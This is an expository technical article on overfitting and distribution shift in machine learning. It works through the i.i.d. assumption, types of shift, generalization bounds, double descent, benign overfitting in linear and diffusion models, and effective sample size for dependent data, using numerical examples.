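# Overfitting and distribution shift when training data are not i.i.d. samples from deployment

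## The i.i.d. assumption and the ways it fails

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer fits a prediction rule, called the model, to training examples whose answers people already know. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph from a roadside camera, with a label, the correct answer for that input, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". After training, the model predicts labels for inputs that don't have them. The standard explanation of why these predictions should be accurate depends on the assumption that the training examples and the later cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

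A model can do well in training but badly in use for two broad reasons. In overfitting, the model fits accidents of its training sample that do not hold in the distribution the sample came from. This can happen even when the i.i.d. assumption is true. In distribution shift, the cases the model is used on come from a different distribution than the training sample did.

A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how bad it is. For a classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training error is the model's average loss on its training examples. Risk is its expected loss on a stated distribution. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes risk as the error over an infinite stream of further examples from that distribution. The training distribution, P, is the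 one the training examples come from, and the deployment distribution, Q, is the one the model meets in use. A model has a separate risk on each, and the risk on Q is the one that affects its users. Nobody can compute either risk exactly, because only samples from P and Q are available.

### What each half of the assumption contributes

Suppose an engineer fixes a model and then measures its error rate on a fresh sample. The "identically distributed" assumption says that the sample comes from P, which makes the expected value of the measured rate exactly the risk on P. If the sample came from some other distribution, the measured rate would converge to a different number as the sample grew, so collecting more data would not correct the error.

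Independence affects how quickly the measured error rate approaches the true risk as the test set grows. When the cases are independent, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel. A model with a risk of 1.58%, measured on 10,000 independent images, will typically show an error rate within about 0.12 percentage points of the true value. If the images are instead 100 scenes, each filmed in 100 almost identical frames, and the model gets all the frames of a scene right or all of them wrong, the typical gap is about 1.25 points, as large as with 100 independent images. The measurement is still centred on the true risk in both cases.

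Training error is different because the engineer uses the same sample both to choose the model and to estimate its error, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. A model that stored every training image with its label would have zero training error but might do no better than guessing on a new image. So i.i.d. data alone do not make training error a good guide to risk on P. Something must also limit which models training can produce, or at least which ones it tends to produce. Parameter count is a poor measure of that limit, since test error can fall, rise and then fall again as models grow (double descent).

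### Deployment error as a sum

The error that matters in use splits into three parts:

risk on Q = training error + (risk on P − training error) + (risk on Q − risk on P)

The first bracket is the overfitting gap and the second is the shift gap. The equation holds without any assumptions because the terms on the right cancel, leaving only the risk on Q. Either gap can be negative. For example, a model trained on hard cases and deployed on easy ones has a negative shift gap, meaning its risk is lower in deployment than on the training distribution.

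A hypothetical classifier for a roadside camera misclassifies 1% of daytime images and 30% of night images. Its developers collected most of their images during working hours, but the camera runs day and night.

| | Error rate | Share of images in training (P) | Share of images in deployment (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 98% | 80% |
| Night | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Overall risk | | 1.58% | 6.8% |

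The risk on P is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. The risk on Q is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%. If the training error was 0.5%, the deployment error consists of 0.5 percentage points of training error, 1.08 of overfitting and 5.22 of shift.

The last figure can be calculated more simply from the 18-percentage-point rise in the share of night images and the error rate, which is 29 points higher at night than by day: 0.18 × 29 = 5.22. The shift gap is the change in the mix of the two states multiplied by the difference in error between them. Poudel (2026) proves this identity in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* for a world that alternates between a calm state and a crisis state, with financial markets as the test case. The gap is zero if the mix stays the same, even if the model does badly in one state, or if the model does equally well in both.

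Suppose the developers reduce the night error from 30% to 10%. The risk on P falls from 1.58% to 1.18%, and a busy team might not think that 0.4 percentage points is worth the effort. On Q, the same improvement lowers the risk from 6.8% to 2.8%, a reduction of 4 percentage points.

The sum does not identify the causes of error, however. A training set of 10,000 images with this mix contains about 200 taken at night, and part of the 30% night error may well come from overfitting to chance features of those 200. Most of that error appears in the sum as shift, because night images become common only in deployment.

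### The ways the assumption fails

The "independent" half of the assumption fails when examples depend on one another. If a clinic photographs both eyes of each patient, the two images are not independent, since the eyes share anatomy and were photographed with the same camera settings. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives this example and that of overlapping windows cut from one continuous signal, where neighbouring windows contain nearly the same measurements. Even if P and Q are identical, such a sample carries less information about P than the same number of independent examples would.

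The "identically distributed" half can fail in several ways, usually named for what changed and what stayed the same. In covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change in frequency while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The camera is an example, since a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also uses the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A model that was right about every input would lose no accuracy under covariate shift. The harm occurs when inputs that were rare in training, and that the model handles poorly, become common.

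Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Seasonal flu is a common example. Suppose that 80% of people with flu and 10% of other patients have a cough, all year round. If the share of a clinic's patients with flu rises from 5% in summer to 30% in winter, the probability that a coughing patient has flu rises from about 30% to about 77%. A model trained on summer patients will still predict that a coughing patient probably does not have flu, so it will miss many winter cases.

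*Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, suggests a rule of thumb: assume covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The term "label shift" is not used uniformly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the appearance of a class that was absent from training, but the textbook's correction for label shift works only if deployment contains no new classes.

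Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drinks, so a model that learned the local word in one place will give the wrong word in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meaning of job titles also change over time. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats are relabelled "dog" and all dogs "cat". Unlabelled pictures would look exactly the same as before, so only new labels would reveal the change.

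Real shifts often combine several types, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the shift gap further. The calculation moves from P's inputs to an intermediate distribution of inputs, compares the model's expected loss there under the old and new relations between input and label, and then moves to Q's inputs. The comparison measures concept shift, and the two moves measure the effect of changed inputs. For the camera, changed inputs account for all 5.22 points. Zhao's warning seems right that the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking whether the part that should have stayed the same did.

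Two further failures concern how P and Q came to differ. One is selective collection, where the process that gathers the data favours some cases over others. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records cover only approved applicants, while its model must judge everyone who applies. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this problem "selective labels" and reports that researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a lending model's accuracy and fairness for the whole pool. Bail decisions raise the same problem, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

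*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a worse case of the problem at a start-up that some of its authors once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company asked university students to donate blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else that had nothing to do with the disease. According to the paper, the usual corrections were unlikely to make the data usable.

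The other failure comes from acting on the model's predictions. The same chapter gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, applicants learn of it and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. This is called performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects a default, and so affects the outcome. A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives examples of both. A site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, while a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it.

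This changes the sum because Q is no longer fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Two models with the same risk on P can then have different deployment distributions and different shift gaps. Retraining on the latest data may not end the shift, since the retrained model produces a new distribution; *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle of optimisation and shift. If the cycle settles, the resulting model is the best available for the data its own deployment generates. Another model might still do better on the different data that its deployment would generate, but the operator could not tell this from the data at hand. A company can also lower its model's error, and even make the shift gap negative, by steering people towards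 behaviour that is easier to predict, though its customers might not welcome this.

### What a random held-out test set measures

The usual way to check a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's error on it afterwards. These test examples played no role in choosing the model, so the model is fixed with respect to them, and measuring its error only requires estimating an average. The random split also means that the test examples come from P, so the test error estimates the risk on P. Subtracting the training error from the test error gives an estimate of the overfitting gap.

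In the camera example, a random test set of 10,000 images contains about 9,800 daytime images and 200 night images. The classifier gets about 98 of the daytime images and 60 of the night images wrong, for an error rate of 1.58%. Subtracting the 0.5% training error leaves the 1.08 points of overfitting. The test set does not capture the 5.22 points of shift, because a random split reproduces the training mix, in which 2% of images are from the night. A random test set of a million images would estimate the 1.58% more precisely but would still miss the shift. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the i.i.d. requirement on such splits "a cornerstone", though practitioners often give it little attention.

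Even the measured overfitting gap is wrong if the examples depend on one another. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, a random split left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. A model can do well on such a test by recognising near-copies of its training images. Assigning each whole group of near-duplicates to one side of the split reduced that 75% to zero.

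Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If a team tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, that error will understate the risk on P, sometimes substantially, because the choice of model depends on the test data (see the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares an old test set with a newly collected one and uses separate terms for this effect and for the shift between the two sets.

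Measuring the shift gap requires information about Q, most directly labelled cases from deployment. Without those, the camera's developers could count their test errors separately for day and night, then calculate the 6.8% if they knew in advance that 20% of deployment images come from the night. Using 25 years of global stock-index data, Poudel found that a penalty computed from the share of crisis periods that actually occurred after training tracked the real gap between training and deployment fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A penalty estimated from the training period alone had no significant correlation with the gap.

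## Why flexible models capture detail and also fit noise

A model can overfit even when the data are i.i.d. and there is no shift. For example, a researcher might use 20 noisy measurements of a quantity that follows a smooth curve to predict new measurements. A straight line has two adjustable coefficients, and if the true curve bends, no line will match it, however many measurements the researcher takes. A polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients and can follow the bend. But the measurements contain only the sum of the curve and the noise, so the coefficients that let the polynomial fit real bends also let it fit bends produced by the noise.

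### Bias and variance

If the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times, each repetition would produce a different fitted curve. Bias is the difference between the average of those curves and the true curve. Variance measures how widely the individual curves scatter around their average. At any given input, the expected squared error on a new measurement is

bias² + variance + variance of the noise

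The line has high bias and low variance, while the degree-15 polynomial has low bias and high variance. For an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance averaged over the training inputs is σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of coefficients and n the number of measurements. If σ² is 0.04 and n is 20, this average is 0.004 for the line and 0.032 for the polynomial. Between the measurements, and especially near the ends of the range, the polynomial's variance can be far larger. With 2,000 measurements, the polynomial's average variance over the training inputs falls to 0.00032, while the line's bias does not change. The best amount of flexibility therefore depends on how much data there is.

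With a fixed amount of data, raising the degree lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the error on new data falls and then rises in a U shape. The traditional advice was to stop near the bottom of the U and to treat a perfect fit to noisy training data as a sign that the degree was too high.

### Bounds on a whole class of models

Statistical learning theory makes this advice precise by measuring the capacity of a model class, the set of models that training could return. One measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three well-placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity is a similar measure. Assign each of n training inputs a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin,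 find the model in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of flips:

E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A value near 0 means that no model in the class can follow random labels, and a value of 1 means that some model can always fit them perfectly.

If the class's capacity is small relative to the number of examples, training error is probably close to risk on P for every model in the class at once, including the one training selects. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) emphasise in their philosophical analysis, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, that this guarantee does not assume the world is simple. It applies equally to a small class of only complicated models. Capacity is also not the same as parameter count. The class of sine waves sin(αx) has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

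*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that these bounds reveal little about large neural networks. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained standard networks once on the true labels and once on random ones, with the same training settings. They also switched off the usual regularisers, techniques for discouraging overfitting such as a penalty on large parameters (weight decay) and training on randomly cropped versions of each image.

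| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisers | Test accuracy, true labels, without regularisers | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% (weight decay only) | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

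Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit the random labels than the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, so the resulting bound permits any gap between training error and risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that considering only the part of the class that training reaches in practice does not solve this, because if that part were small enough for the classical bounds to apply, training error on the random labels would have been high. Regularisers do not explain generalisation either, since the Inception network lost only about three percentage points of test accuracy without them. A measure that depends only on the architecture and settings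 would have the same value whether the network was trained on true or random labels, yet the gap between training and test error was about 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones.

### A bound on the chosen model

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a more suitable kind of bound had existed for decades. The simplest version, the countable-hypothesis bound, starts by giving each possible model h a weight w(h) before anyone looks at the data. The weights must add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

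R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( [ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )

Here R(h) is the risk on P, R̂(h) is the training error, n is the number of independent examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, which is 1 for an error rate. The term ln(1/w(h)) is the penalty for selecting this model after seeing the data, and is larger for models that had a small weight.

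The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the risk of a model fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). Training chooses a model after seeing the sample, so the guarantee has to cover all the candidates at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability among them, giving each model h the share δw(h), so that the total is at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to δw(h) and solving for ε gives the square-root term.

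A compression scheme that describes a model in L bits gives it a weight of 2^−L, so ln(1/w(h)) is about 0.693L. To apply the bound to a trained network, a researcher can compress it, measure the file size in bits and, after a small correction, use that number as L.

Suppose a model compresses to 8,000 bits and the researcher wants 95% confidence. The two logarithms add up to 5,545 + 3 = 5,548. With a million examples, the largest gap the bound allows is √(5,548 / 2,000,000), or about 0.05. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.53, which is nearly useless for an error rate. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as one with a thousand if both have the same training error and compress to the same size.

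Unlike Rademacher complexity, this penalty differs between true and random labels. A network that has memorised random labels from ten classes must store them in some form, which nearly always takes at least 3.32 bits per image under any scheme chosen in advance. The allowed gap is then at least √(ln 10 / 2), or about 1.07. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound correctly guarantees nothing. The bound can be informative for networks trained on real labels. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. By the simple formula above, even a model with no training errors would need to compress to about 500 bytes to receive that guarantee.

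### Soft inductive bias

The formula also suggests designing models that allow a very wide range of solutions, but making training favour those with short descriptions. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Limiting a polynomial to degree 2 is a hard bias because it rules out every other curve. Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias, which penalizes some solutions more than others without ruling any out.

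His main example is a high-degree polynomial with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. Training minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers of the input cost more. If γ is 2, a coefficient on the 15th power costs 16,384 times as much as an equal coefficient on the linear term. When the measurements lie on a straight line, training therefore sets the higher coefficients to zero. When they clearly bend, the improvement in fit is worth the penalty.

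On regression problems of varying complexity, Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and one with this kind of penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on every problem and with every amount of training data. The problems were one-dimensional, and their solutions suited a penalty on high powers, but soft biases have also worked in more realistic models. Networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry predicted the properties of molecules about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

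Ordinary neural networks are trained without a penalty of this form, so the argument only works if large networks have a similar preference anyway. Wilson's evidence is that larger networks can, after training, be compressed to smaller files than smaller networks can. This may be because many of their solutions are flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the training loss. The parameters of a flat solution can be stored with less precision, and flat solutions may make up a larger share of the possible parameter settings in larger networks. To test this idea, Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised competitively with conventionally trained ones, so the optimiser does not seem essential. Wilson still regards the stronger compression bias of larger models as an open question.

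### Whether the preference suits the problem

Penalising high powers helps only if low powers describe the truth well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of a function f that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). The natural guess is 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking remainders after division by 19, also matches all three observations and gives f(0) = 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that match the observations, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0), so a learner with no preference among these functions can do no better than chance.

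This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorems. Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty, because inferring a good preference from them is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a soft preference over a sufficiently rich class can prevent underfitting, but prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. If the preference is unsuitable, the countable-hypothesis bound still holds, but the models that fit the data have long descriptions, so the bound allows a wide gap.

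Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to Wilson's explanation. The length of a description depends on the coding scheme, and for any model there is a scheme that makes it short. The bound is tight only when models that fit real data happen to have short descriptions under a scheme chosen beforehand. Wilson answers that real data are biased towards simplicity, but this is a substantive assumption about the world, and the classical theorems made no assumption of that kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling the preference "simplicity" makes it look better supported than it is.

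Ebtekar and colleagues try to justify the preference with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. They measure length relative to what the learner already knows. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the method in full, though they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that every practical learner still needs restrictive assumptions, so finding that networks favour a certain kind of simplicity is only a starting point for an explanation.

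Neither side disputes the bound. If a trained network compresses to a small file, the guarantee holds whatever the reason for its small size. They disagree about why training on photographs or text so often produces such networks, which remains unexplained.

### Double descent

The U-shaped curve is also incomplete. In double descent, test error peaks and then falls again as the model grows further. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough flexibility to fit every training example exactly. Belkin and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2019 with results for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, although Opper and others had described it about three decades earlier.

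At the threshold, a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are measurements, and only one such curve passes through every point, so it has to bend to fit the noise. With more coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and the training method determines which one results. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

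When the features are independent, equally strong and normally distributed, the variance has an exact formula: σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it. With 100 examples, this gives:

| Coefficients (p) | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a multiple of σ² | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The largest model can still predict poorly even though the error falls on the right. With 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution recovers on average only a tenth of each true coefficient, so it is severely biased. The second descent leads to accurate predictions only if the features that matter are stronger than the rest.

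In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit smooth functions with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves whose average squared size shrinks as the degree rises. For the same coefficient, the degree-10 curve has 1/21 the average squared size of the constant term. The minimum-norm solution therefore uses low degrees for most of the fit and high degrees mainly for the leftover noise. Below the threshold, the number of coefficients had to be chosen carefully to get good results, but almost any number far above it worked.

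Nakkiran and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on double descent in deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how they trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. Double descent appeared both as the network grew and as training went on. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect was most prominent with added label noise and weaker with early stopping (ending training before the model has fully fitted its data).

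More data can even make predictions worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by varying the number of examples while the number of coefficients stays fixed. By the formula above, a model with 100 coefficients has a variance of about σ² with 50 examples and 10σ² with 90, because the extra examples bring the model closer to the threshold. The bias falls at the same time, so the total error rises only if the noise is large enough.

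Double descent has limited practical importance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers do not expect it under common practices such as early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

### Benign overfitting

A model overfits benignly if it fits noisy training data exactly, including the wrong labels, and still predicts well on new data. Wilson uses the term in a weaker sense, for a model that could fit pure noise but generalises when trained on structured data. The difference matters because a network trained on almost noiseless labels can reach zero training error without memorising much noise.

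Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting from two worse outcomes. In tempered overfitting, the model gets the underlying function roughly right, but fitting the noise clearly reduces its accuracy. In catastrophic overfitting, the model fits every training point but is wrong nearly everywhere else, as happens at the peak of double descent.

The clearest cases of benign overfitting come from linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that the minimum-norm solution can interpolate noise and still predict almost as well as possible, under conditions on the covariance of the features. The fitted function is then the sum of a smooth part that gives accurate predictions and a spiky part that fits the noise and has little effect away from the noisy points. The evidence for deep networks is less favourable. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels,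 their networks fitted every training set perfectly and still learned from the correct labels. But test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, which looks more like tempered overfitting.

Description length cannot explain the benign cases either, in which a model memorises noise harmlessly. If 15% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random, a model that fits every label must store at least about 1.09 bits of noise per example. The countable-hypothesis bound then allows a gap of at least 0.61 between training and test error, however large the training set. The bound can still give a useful guarantee for a network that compresses well.

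*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, based on the fact that correcting a network's output on one training example also changes its outputs on other examples and on new inputs. Training quickly shrinks some patterns of error and hardly changes others. Litman and Guo call the patterns that hardly change a reservoir and prove that error left there doesn't affect predictions for new inputs. Training can still fit some noise outside the reservoir, but the random parts of successive updates tend to cancel, while the parts that reflect real structure add up. Unlike many earlier theories, theirs allows the network's internal features to change substantially during training.

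Exact interpolation is a difficult case for this theory. Under squared loss, a network that has fitted every noisy label has no error left in the reservoir, so only the cancelling of random updates could protect its predictions from the noise.

Algorithmic stability is another candidate explanation. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting predictions, and a stable method has a small gap between training error and risk. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) proves a version of this result that follows the model throughout training, and argues that in some of the benign linear-regression cases, replacing one example can change individual predictions substantially even though the average error stays small. Stability can therefore explain generalisation in some interpolating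 models but not all.

### Diffusion models

Research published in 2026 found that overfitting is not benign in diffusion models, even though their training resembles ordinary regression, where very large models can overfit harmlessly. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, developers add noise to real images and fit a network to predict the added noise.

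*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis et al., 2026) proves that a diffusion model with any network architecture can closely fit both its training objective and the true distribution only if the number of training examples grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. When the researchers trained increasingly wide networks to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, the generated images went from poor, to good and new, to copies of training images.

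An overparameterised regression has many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and some of them predict well. For a diffusion model, however, the best possible fit to the training objective is a denoiser that pulls noisy inputs back towards the training images, and generating images with it reproduces them. Favouring some perfect fits over others therefore does not help, because they all reproduce the training images.

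Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that test error falls, rises and falls again, but ends above its first minimum. They trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, giving each photograph a fixed number of noisy versions. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of values to fit, which is about 16.8 million for 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels with 8 noisy versions each.

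In normal training, every pass through the data adds fresh noise to each image, and a typical model makes about 2,000 passes. This moves the peak in test error to model sizes far larger than those in use. But in the simplified model that Urfin and colleagues solved exactly, test error starts to rise at a model size that depends on the number of images, not the number of passes. Practitioners therefore see only the rising part of the curve, which is consistent with the U shape that Farghly and colleagues observed.

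Large diffusion models can still be the best choice if training stops early. The time a model needs to learn the images' general structure does not depend on the size of the training set, but the time before it starts to memorise them grows in proportion to that size. In experiments with faces, large networks stopped at the right moment had lower test error than any small network trained to the end. With early stopping, showing the network a larger number of noisy versions of each photograph also improved the generated images, although the gains eventually levelled off. The experiments used one dataset and networks much smaller than the leading image generators, so the best stopping times for those generators may differ.

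### New draws from P

All of these guarantees concern new draws from P. The proof of the countable-hypothesis bound starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the examples to be independent and the expected loss on each to equal the risk on P. Suppose the roadside-camera classifier compresses to 8,000 bits, and its developers trained it on a million independent images with a training error of 0.5%. The bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its risk on P is at most 5.8%, and the true risk is 1.58%. In deployment, where night images are ten times as common as in P, its error rate is 6.8%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound does not take the deployment mix into account.

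## Training examples that depend on one another

If the million roadside images in the last example were consecutive video frames, the proof behind the 5.8% guarantee would no longer apply, even if P and Q were identical. The amount of information in such a training set depends on how strongly the frames are correlated. Dependence can also make a test misleading, as the near-duplicate images in *E-Waste-Bench* did.

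### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the sample. For an average, this is the number of independent values whose average would have the same variance. The average of n independent values, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. Positive correlation between the values increases the variance of their average, so the effective sample size is less than n.

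In a first-order autoregressive series, each value's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise, so values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the average by about

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

If neighbouring values correlate at 0.9, the factor is 19, and 1,000 points are worth about 53 independent ones.

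Suppose that any two images of the same patient have correlation ρ, and that images of different patients are independent. With m images per patient, the effective sample size is the total number of images divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 patients with 20 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Taking 1,000 images of each patient instead of 20 would raise the effective sample size only to about 100, while adding 50 new patients with 20 images each would double it to about 190.

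The same sample can have different effective sizes for different purposes. The 1,000 autoregressive points give a poor estimate of the mean but a good one of ρ itself, with a standard error of about √((1 − ρ²)/n), or 0.014. A series of the same length with no correlation would give 0.032. When developers test a model, the relevant correlation is between its losses on different cases, which may be weaker than the correlation between the cases themselves. (Giving examples unequal weights also lowers the effective sample size, even if they are independent.)

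### Mixing and blocking

These formulas apply to an average chosen in advance, but a bound on a trained model has to cover whichever model training selects. The usual approach is to assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that dependence fades with distance. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, measure the fading with the coefficient

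β(k) = max over n of E[ max over A of | Pr(A | past up to time n) − Pr(A) | ]

where A is any event that depends only on what happens from time n + k onwards. In words, β(k) is the most that knowing the past can change the probability of something at least k steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. A series is β-mixing if β(k) approaches zero as k grows. For an autoregressive series with normally distributed noise, it shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, ρᵏ is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100.

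Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, extended the theory of independent data to such series by comparing them with sequences of independent blocks. In the version that Mohri and Rostamizadeh use, the argument goes as follows:

1. Cut the m points into 2μ blocks of a consecutive points each, so that m = 2aμ.
2. Set aside every other block, which leaves μ blocks separated by gaps of about a steps.
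3. Replace these μ blocks with blocks that have the same internal dependence but are independent of one another. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
4. Apply the i.i.d. theory to the μ blocks, treating the average loss in each block as a single observation. Then repeat the argument for the blocks set aside.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

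R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2ℜ_μ + M √( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)

The training error R̂(h) still uses all m points. The next term is twice the Rademacher complexity of the models' losses, calculated for only μ independent points, so a class that could not fit random labels on m points may have a much higher complexity here. M is the largest possible loss. The replacement in step 3 uses part of the permitted failure probability δ, leaving δ′. If the blocks are too short, δ′ falls below zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

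For a million points with β(k) = 0.9ᵏ and an error rate as the loss, blocks of 125 points give μ = 4,000. At 95% confidence, the last term is then about 0.022, compared with about 0.001 for a million independent points. The same blocking argument works for the countable-hypothesis bound, where the effect is worse. For a model that compresses to 8,000 bits, the largest gap the bound allows rises from 0.05 to 0.83, so the guarantee is practically useless.

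Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them. When β(k) falls exponentially, the block length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sample size m. Slower mixing requires much more data. For kernel classifiers, which label an input by its similarity to training examples, Mohri and Rostamizadeh analyze the case where β(k) falls as a power of k. If β(k) falls as 1/k², the slowest term in their bound shrinks as m^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent data.

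Nobody knows β(k) for most real data. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, note that there is no practical way to find the mixing rate of an unknown process, or even to establish that it mixes, without knowing more about its structure. Some data clearly don't mix. For example, two images of the same patient share that patient's anatomy even if taken ten years apart, but the patients themselves can serve as independent blocks.

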